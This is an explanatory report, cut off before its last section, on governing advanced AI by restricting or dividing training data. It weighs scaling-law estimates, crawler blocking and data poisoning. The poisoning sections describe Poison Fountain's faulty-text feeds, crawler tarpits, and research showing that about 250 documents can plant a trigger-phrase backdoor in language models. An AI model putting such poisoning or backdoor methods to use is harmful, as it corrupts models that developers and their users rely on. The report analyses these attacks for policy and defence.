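# Restricting and dividing training data to govern advanced AI: the proposals and their costs

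## What restricting data means, and how it differs from poisoning it

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that learn from examples. Developers gather these examples (text, computer code, images and other records) into a training corpus, which largely determines what the model can do. Some researchers therefore propose to govern advanced AI by controlling who may collect, buy or use which data. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) call this "frontier data governance" in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They describe it as neglected compared with controls on computing power and tests of models before release, the two approaches policymakers have mostly pursued.

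Many older rules already limit what data developers can collect. Privacy law protects the people who appear in records, copyright protects authors, and censorship protects governments from their critics. These rules can affect AI, sometimes heavily, but nobody designed them to make advanced models safer or to slow their development. They are more useful as evidence of what restrictions do than as examples of AI governance. Data poisoning, which has its own supporters, differs from restriction because it leaves the data open to everyone but corrupts it.

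### How data reaches a model

Developers train a model in stages, using different data in each. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the text in a large corpus, much of it from the public web. Developers measure this text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and a large corpus contains trillions of them. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour with smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers written by paid experts and practice tasks with graded results. A customer or an outsider may later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own.

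Data also reaches a model after training has ended. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) treats any information a model receives in training or in use as data, because a chatbot can now base its answers on documents in the user's prompt or pages it looks up. Whatever the kind of restriction, keeping a document out of the training corpus achieves little if the model can fetch it on request.

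Gupta and colleagues also think regulators have been measuring the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, singled out models by how much computation was used to train them. Yet a small model can beat a large one at a particular job. In the paper's example, a model with 170 million parameters (learned numbers) scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in pictures, while one with three billion scored 73.4. The example is weaker than it looks, since the two models differ in design as well as in data. But it is reasonable to worry that, for a narrow and dangerous skill, a small specialised dataset may matter more than size.

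Hausenloy and colleagues map the people and companies who supply training data. Producers, such as social media users, journalists, scientists and businesses with websites, create the data. Aggregators collect it in bulk. Google and Meta do this for their own use, while Common Crawl uses a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, to build a public archive that anyone can train on. Vendors sell or license data. They include picture agencies such as Getty Images and firms such as Scale AI, which supplies labelled training material. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind then clean the data they have gathered and train on it.

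A rule can apply at any of these points, but restricting producers means dealing with millions of website owners, while vendors are a far smaller group of companies that already keep customer accounts.

### Access limits, segmentation and fragmentation

An access limit is a rule or technical barrier that controls who may obtain a dataset and for what use. For example, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lets its customers block AI crawlers. More than a million had chosen to do so by July 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

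Data segmentation sorts data into classes or pools with different access rules. For example, a genetic archive might leave most of its records open to everyone and move those on the most dangerous viruses into a separate pool that only vetted scientists can access.

Fragmentation is the division of the internet, or of data flows, into parts that exchange little information, usually by country or language. China's national filtering system, which blocks Wikipedia and most of Google's services, is the best-known example. The Chinese government built it for censorship, long before language models' training data became a concern.

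The terms overlap in practice. Segmentation only labels data unless access limits enforce it, and if enough countries limit each other's access, the result is fragmentation, whether or not anyone intended it.

### What the restrictions are meant to achieve

Proposals to restrict data mix three aims, and a measure that serves one of them can be useless for another.

Some people want to restrict data to slow AI progress in general. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that bigger models need more data, that good public data is finite (estimates they cite have it running out between 2026 and 2032), and that a shortage would hold back even a company with plenty of chips. They overstate the need for data when they say it grows roughly in line with computing power. It does grow, but under the standard rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, four times the computing power calls for only twice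 the data. To slow progress this way, a measure has to shrink the total supply for every leading developer. A leak of a few thousand documents therefore makes no difference, but a good substitute for the missing text undoes the whole effect.

Denying models one dangerous capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, is a much narrower task. It may involve only a handful of datasets, and the rest of the corpus can stay as it is. This has little effect on most users of data, but a single leaked copy may be enough to defeat the measure.

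Some governments and companies want to deny data to a rival while continuing to use it themselves, because they care about relative position. A ban on sales to a rival state could achieve that aim and still leave the world's most advanced models as capable as before. It can even work against a general slowdown, since a government trying to stay ahead has a strong incentive to give its own companies more data.

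A claim that "data controls work" therefore means little until someone says which of these aims they have in mind.

### Why data is harder to control than chips

Controls on chips are somewhat effective because chips are physical objects with a highly centralised supply chain. A chip in use in one data centre is not available to another, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Data has almost none of these properties, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge at length.

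Data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves it fully available to others. A thousand developers can train on the same encyclopedia at once, and a supplier who passes on a copy still has the original. Copying also costs next to nothing. A trillion tokens of English, enough for serious pretraining, takes up roughly four or five terabytes as plain text and fits on one desktop hard drive. It is also difficult to keep others from using data. Once a file has been on the open web, its owner has no practical way to find every copy, let alone recall them. Storing and sending data takes so little equipment that a buyer and a seller can trade it without any regulator noticing.

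Chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, so a country without a supply of new chips falls further behind every year. A dataset copied in 2020, however, is as useful as ever for everything except recent events.

Models can also generate training data. Synthetic data is training material that a model or program produces, rather than material from people or the world. It could undermine restriction because a developer can make it privately, leaving no supplier to regulate. Hausenloy and colleagues note that developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, so an earlier internal version of a model may be able to write dangerous training material that the public version would refuse to write. They are somewhat reassured that synthetic data could not yet replace human data, but that judgement rests on a 2024 survey and is probably the part of their argument that has become outdated fastest.

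All of this applies much more to published data than to private data. A hospital's records or a laboratory's unpublished results exist in only a few places, and their holders can refuse to share them. Restriction is most likely to work before data is released, since afterwards it mostly hinders people who follow rules.

### The broadest proposal

Despite these difficulties, Hausenloy and colleagues think data deserves a place alongside chips and model tests, and theirs is the broadest plan for giving it one. They review ten mechanisms that already have some use or study behind them, including licences and background checks for dangerous datasets and limits on who may fine-tune a powerful model. To these they add five recommendations:

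- Data producers would plant canary tokens, unique strings that reveal unauthorised use, in hazardous documents.
- Developers would have to filter malicious or harmful content out of their datasets before training.
- Developers and vendors above a certain threshold would report their datasets to an outside auditor.
- Developers and vendors would secure their datasets, and their programs for generating synthetic data, as strictly as developers now secure a model's parameters.
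- Vendors would verify the identity of customers who buy certain kinds or amounts of data, as banks do with account holders.

The case for securing training data is that a thief with the pretraining data could build a model of similar quality, and that stolen post-training data could improve a hostile developer's model. The paper acknowledges that securing the data would not fully protect it, because attackers can sometimes extract passages from a finished model by questioning it, and there are few if any accepted defences against this.

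The plan would start with canary tokens, which would show regulators how much unauthorised use is going on. Reporting and customer checks would follow, then filtering and security "if necessary". This order keeps early costs low, but it delays, perhaps permanently, filtering and security, the two measures that most directly keep dangerous material away from models and thieves.

None of the five recommendations caps how much data a developer may use. Slower scaling is one of the paper's stated motives, along with preventing misuse and keeping models in line with human values, but the measures mostly target dangerous content and let governments see what is happening. Denying data to a rival state is not a stated motive, though customer checks would help with it. The paper does not estimate how much capability any measure would remove, and leaves that to later research. The bigger problem is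 that most of the scheme binds only developers who submit to it. A developer who works in secret can ignore the canary tokens and file no reports, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that international coordination would have to deal with such developers.

### Poisoning as a rival approach

People who poison data let developers' crawlers collect it instead of trying to block them. They supply false or harmful material, hoping that the resulting models will work worse or misbehave.

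The most openly political project of this kind is Poison Fountain, which came to public notice in January 2026 (Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025). It supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers. On its website, according to Futurism, the project cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species and declares, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies, but nothing in the reporting confirms this. The same insider dismissed regulation because the technology has already spread worldwide and nobody can stop it, and said that "what's left is weapons".

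The argument that AI has spread too widely to regulate seems to apply equally to poisoning. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are already on many private machines, and so are copies of the web from before 2026. Poisoning cannot affect either, because it only works on future training runs. Regulators at least have the advantage that only a few companies train the largest models, and their locations are known.

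Crawler traps, also called tarpits, have the more modest purpose of wasting a crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, answers an AI crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. When Zhang and colleagues sent a test crawler into an ordinary site, it finished after 395 requests. In a similar site built with a trap called Iocaine, it still had more than 5,000 addresses waiting when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. Any crawler operator can easily counter these traps by limiting how much the crawler takes from one site. That limit may satisfy a website owner whose main complaint was the load on the server.

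The movement to poison training data is small. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 930,000 posts in 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed some concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, and 64 concerned crawler traps. Tools that artists use to disguise their images were far more popular. Poison Fountain's developer wrote over half of the posts in the project's forum.

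### How well poisoning works

The best-known poisoning result comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents could train a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. This worked in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This contradicted the common assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus. Further training on clean data weakened the trigger somewhat, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that planted behaviour can survive clean post-training. It also found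 that the behaviour grew stronger with model size between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, while the models' general ability stayed the same.

That last finding counts against Poison Fountain, whose supporters want to make models worse across the board. The experiments produced models that work normally until something triggers the hidden behaviour. Making a model less capable in general would presumably take far more material, though neither team tested this. On this evidence, poisoning is a serious security problem but a poor way to slow AI down.

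How much bad material gets past developers is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found errors in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain documents they checked by hand. A public code filter still passed 93.6% of the project's code, compared with 95.0% of real code, because such filters check a document's form and not whether it is correct. Public filters for ordinary text removed between half and nearly all of Poison Fountain's prose, depending on the filter, and at least 93% of the output of Nepenthes and Iocaine.

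Very little of this material seems to have reached public datasets so far. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain's own feed. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, found one page from a trap. The true figures are higher, because these counts cover only sites whose owners had announced their use of these tools, though developers can also use those announcements to exclude the sites. Zhang and colleagues did not test any AI company's private filters or train a model on the material, so their work does not show whether Poison Fountain has damaged anything.

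### Poisoning and restriction compared

A restriction can apply to one dataset, through a licence, or to one buyer, through a customer check, without affecting anyone else. Poisoners can choose which visitors to deceive, but they cannot control where the material goes next. If it ends up in Common Crawl, it reaches university groups and small companies as well as the largest companies, which are likely to be the best equipped to filter it out. Poisoning a model's training data with faulty code or false sports reports also does not remove the model's knowledge of pathogens.

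Restrictions are also easier to undo than poisoning. A website can readmit crawlers and a regulator can widen a licence, although nobody can recall a dataset after its release. Poison stays in every copy of an archive. Poison Fountain generates a new document for each request, so a developer cannot remove the poison by searching for known texts. A developer who discovers the problem after training must either train further on clean data, with uncertain results, or start again.

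The law treats restricting data and poisoning it very differently. A website owner who blocks crawlers, or a vendor who turns away a buyer, is usually exercising ordinary rights, and a government ban rests on a statute that courts can examine. Researchers at Monash University, writing in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), say the legal position of individuals who poison data is unclear. They note that these individuals might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse laws, and that the EU's AI Act requires developers to prevent and detect poisoning.

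They also defend poisoning on moral grounds, arguing that if AI companies damage people's rights and livelihoods with the state's approval, it could be civil disobedience of the kind that the philosopher John Rawls thought a just society needs. Poison Fountain fits this poorly, because Rawls had in mind a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, while the project's members are anonymous and see no use in lawmaking.

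The Monash researchers themselves raise what seems to be the most serious objection, that people trust AI systems too much and will believe the corrupted answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that misinformation groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. The claim probably came through live lookup, not training, and anyone could check it in a minute. Errors in medical or banking software are harder to check. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models with narrower datasets and fewer security checks, which makes them easier to harm than the companies the poisoners are angry with.

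Restriction hurts bystanders too, mainly researchers and small firms who lose access to data they were using harmlessly. But they know they have lost it and can complain, apply for an exemption or look for other data, whereas a patient who gets bad advice from a poisoned model does not know anything is wrong.

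## How much a smaller training corpus would slow AI

How much a smaller training corpus would slow AI depends on how much worse a model becomes when it has less text to learn from. Researchers have measured this for pretraining and summarised their results in a short formula. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a large cut in data would weaken a developer's model and how much of that loss the developer could recover.

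### The formula

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. Its loss measures how badly it predicts unfamiliar text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15%.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

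L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited data would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

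The team tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older model, had four times as many parameters and was trained on roughly a quarter of the text, using about the same computing power. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. For a given amount of computing power, then, a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one.

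### A cut from 10 trillion tokens to 1 trillion

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter, but a restriction leaves it with 1 trillion tokens of the same average quality. If the developer trains on them once, the size term stays the same and the data term grows by a factor of 10^b. The table shows the results with the 2022 constants and with the re-estimate by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

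| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size term, 500 billion parameters | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Data term, 10 trillion tokens | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| Data term, 1 trillion tokens | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| Rise in loss from the cut | 0.085 | 0.048 |

With the 2022 constants, the cut adds about twice as much loss as the whole size term. A larger model can at best reduce the size term to zero, so no increase in model size could offset the cut. With the re-estimated constants, the cut still adds more loss than the size term, but only slightly (0.048 against 0.041), and the constants are uncertain enough that this gap could easily disappear.

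The re-estimate is probably better. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 constants fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed that the fit was poor because averaging the errors, instead of adding them up, had made its fitting program stop too early. The 2022 constants also imply an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20.

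More recent refits of the same data agree with the correction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports nearly identical constants, which give the same rise of 0.048. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which treats a model's width and depth separately, finds a data exponent of 0.34.

The formula itself has drawn more criticism than the constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) concludes that it does not predict large runs well from small ones. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which size and data interact, which cut the error in predicting bigger models by about two thirds on one large collection of training runs. The constants also vary with the text. All of these formulas were fitted to fairly small past models, and the example extrapolates far beyond that range. The largest models in the 2022 experiments had about 16 billion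 parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens.

A rise of 0.048 in loss lowers the typical probability of the right token from 15.0% to 14.3%. By the same formula, the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was only 0.02 to 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on the exam questions. The same change in loss may not bring the same improvement in a much stronger model, but the comparison suggests that users would notice the cut in training data.

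Under the re-estimated constants, the restricted model would perform about as well as a well-balanced model trained with one fifteenth of the original computing power. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a rate assumed here for illustration, that would put the developer about two years behind.

A two-year delay would be substantial, but this estimate assumes that the developer makes only one pass over a tenth of the text, which uses a tenth of the computing power. A real developer would also use the rest of its chips, which would probably shorten the delay.

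### Repeated passes over the same text

The simplest use of spare chips is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much this helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

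Later passes help less, because the model has already learned much of what the text contains. The paper expresses this as an effective amount of data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have the same value:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at 15.4. For ten passes over 1 trillion tokens, R is 9 and D′ is 7.8 trillion. With the re-estimated constants, the data term then falls from 0.085 to 0.040, close to the 0.037 for the full corpus. On this calculation, repetition reverses more than 90% of the increase in the data term caused by using the smaller corpus.

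That figure is too generous even by the paper's own account. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the original formula absurdly predicts the same improvement from a larger model whether it trains on a billion tokens or on one. They therefore discount parameters beyond what the unique text can support. With 1 trillion unique tokens, 500 billion parameters count as only about 270 billion. Under this discount and the paper's constants, ten passes over the text undo a little over three quarters of the damage. The resulting model performs like one trained with about two fifths of the original computing power, a delay of seven or eight months if computing power grows fourfold a year.

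Two studies from 2026 suggest that a smaller corpus would slow AI more than the 2023 formula predicts. That formula assumes that extra passes over the data can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they do become harmful, because a model starts to memorise its corpus instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. They add a penalty to the 2023 formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats and N/U is the size of the model relative to its unique text. The new formula fits better than the old one, even on the 2023 team's own data.

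The penalty changes what a developer short of text should do. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the best choice under the original formula was a model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the data. Under the new formula, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model was clearly better. They also reduced the penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameter values small. The penalty therefore depends partly on the training method, which developers can improve.

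Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A second pass was worth nearly as much as new data. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. In the example, that is 5.5 passes. After ten passes, the 9 trillion repeated tokens would therefore be worth less than 4.5 trillion fresh ones, and the whole run less than 5.5 trillion, well short of 7.8 trillion.

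Repeating the data could help much less than this. The same paper gives a separate formula for the harm from repetition, and in the example that harm is larger than the entire damage from the cut. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten passes over the data would leave the model worse off than one. But the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the example, so it is unclear whether it applies at that scale.

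Four passes are a safer choice. Under the 2023 formula, four passes over 1 trillion tokens are worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, models of up to a billion parameters all trained on the same billion tokens, and over four passes the repeated tokens were worth 0.59 to 0.81 times as much as fresh ones. At the lower figure, the four passes in the example would be worth about 2.8 trillion fresh tokens. If these values hold for large models, four passes would undo more than half of the rise in the data term on either estimate.

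Even under the optimistic formula, 1 trillion tokens can be worth at most 16.4 trillion unique tokens, however often they are repeated. A restriction that lasted many years would therefore set a developer back more as chips improved, because a competitor with ample text could keep scaling up while the restricted developer could not.

### How much text there is

To limit a developer to 1 trillion training tokens, governments would have to block access to more than 99% of the world's text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text and says that leading models then used about 15 trillion. Removing nine tenths of that stock would still have left 30 trillion tokens, twice what those models used.

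Raw totals overstate the amount of useful data because developers discard a lot of poor text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and text in languages other than English as already in short supply. A restriction that removed the best sources first would do more harm than the token count suggests. Developers would lose less if they could choose which trillion tokens to keep.

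Developers may run out of public text even if no one restricts training data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expect the largest training corpus to equal the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain, which means improving a small model by training it on more text than the 20-token rule suggests.

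In an earlier version of this forecast, which Muennighoff and colleagues cited in 2023, high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The two versions do not contradict each other, because they measure different things, but the change shows how much the forecast date depends on what counts as usable text. "Running out" is a misleading phrase, because the text does not disappear. Corpora stop growing as fast as computing power, and developers have to find something else to improve.

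AI developers have expected for years to outgrow the supply of training text, and they have been working on substitutes. A government that restricts text now would therefore be cutting a supply that the industry is already trying to replace.

### Substitutes for human text

One group of substitutes gets more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a developer could do with a fixed corpus and unlimited chips. Its best recipe combines repeated passes over the data, stronger safeguards against memorising, larger models and ensembles, in which the developer averages the predictions of separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the recipe needed about a fifth as much data as the standard method to perform equally well. An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run, but the researchers kept 83% of the benefit by training a single model, an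 eighth of the ensemble's size, on its outputs.

If that fivefold saving held at 1 trillion tokens, it would offset much of a tenfold cut. In the paper's projections, the saving persists at larger scale, but nobody has shown it with a corpus five thousand times bigger. The saving also includes the gains from repetition, so multiplying it by the 7.8 from the earlier calculation would count those gains twice.

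Other types of data can partly replace restricted text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into an English corpus could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested models only on English tasks. A restriction on books and news sites would therefore slow AI less if it left code available.

Synthetic data is even more flexible. Caputo observes that a company with enough chips can use them to make training data. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the result. For example, a model can attempt a programming problem a hundred times, and the developer can keep only the solutions that run correctly, so the final dataset is better than the model's average answer.

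Developers can also train a model by having it practice on graded tasks. The model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This requires tasks and a reliable way to grade them, which some companies now sell, but hardly any new human text. Caputo, writing in early 2025, describes the first "reasoning" models, which developers trained partly this way, as a possible route around a shortage of text. These models improved much more at coding than at writing, probably because it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether an essay is good.

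Post-training seems to be the biggest gap in any plan to slow AI by restricting text. The formula covers only how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so a developer could fall two years behind on loss and make up much of the difference in post-training, at least in mathematics and programming. A weaker pretrained model probably benefits less from practice, since it has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce anything, but none of the studies above measures how much less.

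The substitutes all add little new information about the world. A model can practise algebra indefinitely without outside help, but it cannot learn through practice how an unpublished virus strain behaved in a laboratory unless the answer follows from something it has already learned or it has a very good simulation.

### General text and specialised data

That weakness is the best reason to think regulators could do more with specialised data than with general text. Caputo makes the case cautiously. Much AI regulation depends on computing power, and it would become less effective if progress came to depend on something else. Data could then be a useful point of control, but only if particular capabilities turn out to require particular sources. Otherwise, Caputo thinks data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to progress, because synthetic data is improving.

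The paper suggests two ways to use such a point of control. A government could require developers to report when they train on more than a certain amount of data, or on sensitive kinds, and then test the resulting models more strictly. For example, a model specialised for biological research might face extra requirements. Alternatively, a government or private body could hold the sensitive data itself, give only vetted researchers access, and track copies to trace any leak.

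The worked example partly supports the distinction between general text and specialised data. A restriction on general text has to remove nearly all of it from nearly every source, and training repeatedly on the remaining text still recovers a good part of the loss. A specialised dataset may be small enough to withhold completely, and repetition cannot help a developer who has none of it.

Removing a small dataset on one field would do almost no damage to the model's other abilities. If the dataset contains 1 billion of the original 10 trillion tokens, the re-estimated formula predicts that removing it would raise the overall loss by about one millionth. The model might still lose nearly all of its ability in that field. The formula cannot show whether it would, because it averages over all text. Finding out would take experiments on specific subjects.

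The argument fails if the restriction is incomplete. A developer who obtains a tenth of a specialised dataset can train on it repeatedly, just as with general text, and may even get more out of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that its improved methods made additional training on mathematical text 17.5 times as data-efficient as the ordinary approach. Mathematics is unusually favourable because so much of it follows from general rules. Such methods should help much less with a collection of measurements, where one entry reveals little about the next.

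A regulator gains more by controlling a dataset when more of it consists of facts that nobody can deduce or simulate, and when fewer people already hold it. Controlling general web text is less useful because much of its content can be deduced or simulated and many people already have copies.

### Who keeps the old copies

Nobody can recall the copies of the existing web already in circulation, so a new rule can only limit what people collect from then on. The discussion so far has instead assumed that a restriction can take text away from a developer.

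Companies that already have large corpora would therefore lose little at first. A newcomer with the same number of chips but only 1 trillion tokens would perform like a company with between a fifteenth and two fifths as many chips, depending on how well repeating the data worked. An established company could also use its existing models to write synthetic data for the next ones, which a newcomer without a good model could not do.

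Old copies of the web go out of date slowly, and a company can license a modest amount of recent news to fill the gap. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, the amount of web text grows at a roughly constant rate, while computing power for training grows exponentially. Each year's new pages are therefore a shrinking share of all web text, and a company with a full archive loses very little by missing a year or two of them.

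This matters for competition as well as safety. Caputo expects that if bigger pretraining runs stop being worthwhile, chips will become easier to get and many more companies will catch up with the leaders. A late restriction on data would make catching up harder, because newcomers would lack a corpus collected before the restriction. Caputo warns that artificial bottlenecks can concentrate the industry and let established companies profit from the rules.

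People outside the large companies would also have some of the advantage if they downloaded a public archive before the restrictions began. This would help universities and small firms that planned ahead, as well as developers who intend to ignore the rules.

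## Closing websites to AI crawlers

Since 2023 many website owners have refused AI companies' crawlers, limiting what new training corpora can contain. They usually do so to protect their copyright, income or servers. Some people who want AI to slow down hope to use these refusals to slow the whole industry. So far the refusals seem to have hindered developers little, while researchers and archives have lost access to many of the same pages.

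### How a site refuses a crawler

Website owners usually turn away AI crawlers with a text file called robots.txt, placed at a standard address on the site. A compliant crawler reads this file first, looks for rules under its own name and skips the pages they disallow. Two lines are enough to refuse OpenAI's training crawler, one naming GPTBot and the other disallowing the whole site. Other crawlers need their own entries, such as ClaudeBot for Anthropic and CCBot for Common Crawl. Google offers a separate label, Google-Extended, that lets owners keep Google from training its Gemini models on the pages it crawls.

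A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler that ignores it, and such a crawler gets the same pages as a human visitor. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested which bots obeyed as a site's robots.txt rules were tightened in stages. Bots that gather pages for AI search had a compliance score of about 0.90 out of 1 when the file only required a 30-second wait between pages, 0.67 when it closed most pages, and 0.35 when it closed all of them. The large companies' own crawlers may comply more. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which major AI crawlers generally respected the file and another in which compliance was moderate, partly because some bots use false names.

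Network-level blocking is harder to ignore. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that carries its traffic, examines each request and refuses those it identifies as coming from AI crawlers. A crawler can still get through by posing as an ordinary browser. In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers this way.

Logins and paywalls are even stronger barriers if the server withholds the text until a visitor signs in. The crawler's operator then has to get an account, find a flaw in the paywall or look for a copy elsewhere.

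Licence terms, such as a site's terms of service, may forbid training, but they do not technically prevent a crawler from copying the pages. If one does, the owner has to sue, and courts do not always enforce the terms. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) describes a US case in which the social network X tried to enforce its terms against Bright Data, a company that collects web data. The court refused, partly because X did not own the posts and had already made them public.

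Some website owners would rather charge AI crawlers than block them. Under Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, a site can respond to a crawler's request with a price and release the page only if the operator pays. The system is a network block that lets paying crawlers through, so a crawler that can evade the block by disguising itself can also avoid the charge.

### Crawling for training and fetching for a user

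A training crawler copies pages in bulk, and a model may learn from them permanently. An AI assistant can fetch a single page when a user asks about it. The model uses that page to write its answer, but its parameters don't change.

Fetches of this second kind grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a human starts the request. Anthropic's bots follow robots.txt for both kinds of fetch. A site owner who refuses both companies in robots.txt may therefore stop these fetches from Anthropic but not from OpenAI.

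Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that AI tools should be able to fetch pages for users, but accepts that a site may reasonably refuse training crawlers. Its author uses an AI tool to check drafts against their sources, and the tool won't read pages from The New York Times and NBC News. Blocking these fetches does almost nothing to slow the training of new models and makes existing ones less useful. Publishers have a different reason to block them, because an answer based on a freshly fetched article can replace a visit to the site.

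### Refusal as a way to slow AI

One proposal is for data owners to form a cartel modelled on OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and make AI companies pay for everything they train on. The precedent is the 1973 oil embargo, which quadrupled the price of oil within months. Stronger data laws would help by letting people sue over even a remote connection between their data and a chatbot's output. Companies would have to find ways to train models on less data, and safety researchers would gain time to prepare for more powerful systems.

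The comparison with oil is weak. A developer keeps every dataset it has copied, so it doesn't have to replace data the way importers replace the oil they burn. OPEC also has only a few members, while millions of people own text on the web. Any of these owners can profit by selling when the others refuse. Even a successful cartel would mainly raise the price of data, which the richest companies can best afford.

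The proposed right to sue would do much more than the cartel, because a company liable for every connection between an answer and a web page, however remote, probably could not offer a general chatbot at all. But nobody can reliably trace most chatbot answers to particular pages, so courts would often have to guess. University researchers who release models could also face these lawsuits.

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, has also argued for restricting the data available to AI companies. Legal restrictions do not depend on millions of owners acting together as a cartel, and artists and publishers already have reasons to demand them. That makes an alliance with these groups attractive to people whose main concern is the danger from advanced AI.

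Some people who would welcome slower progress still oppose such an alliance. They point out that AI also improves through computing power and better algorithms, which a data restriction does not limit. If a government later lifted the restriction, capabilities could jump. Their main objection is that copyright restricts data according to who owns it, which has little to do with danger. A law that confined training to public-domain text could deprive safety researchers of useful material, and it might be hard to replace with a better law.

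The objection about ownership is the most convincing, because a copyright rule can block crawlers from a newspaper's sports pages while leaving a free scientific paper on dangerous viruses open to them. The worry about safety research is more speculative, because it isn't tied to any specific safety method that depends on the closed material. Supporters of an alliance with artists and publishers reply that these groups will campaign anyway, so safety advocates should try to influence them early. That is a good reason to talk to them, but it doesn't show that the laws they prefer are a good way to govern AI.

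### How many sites refuse

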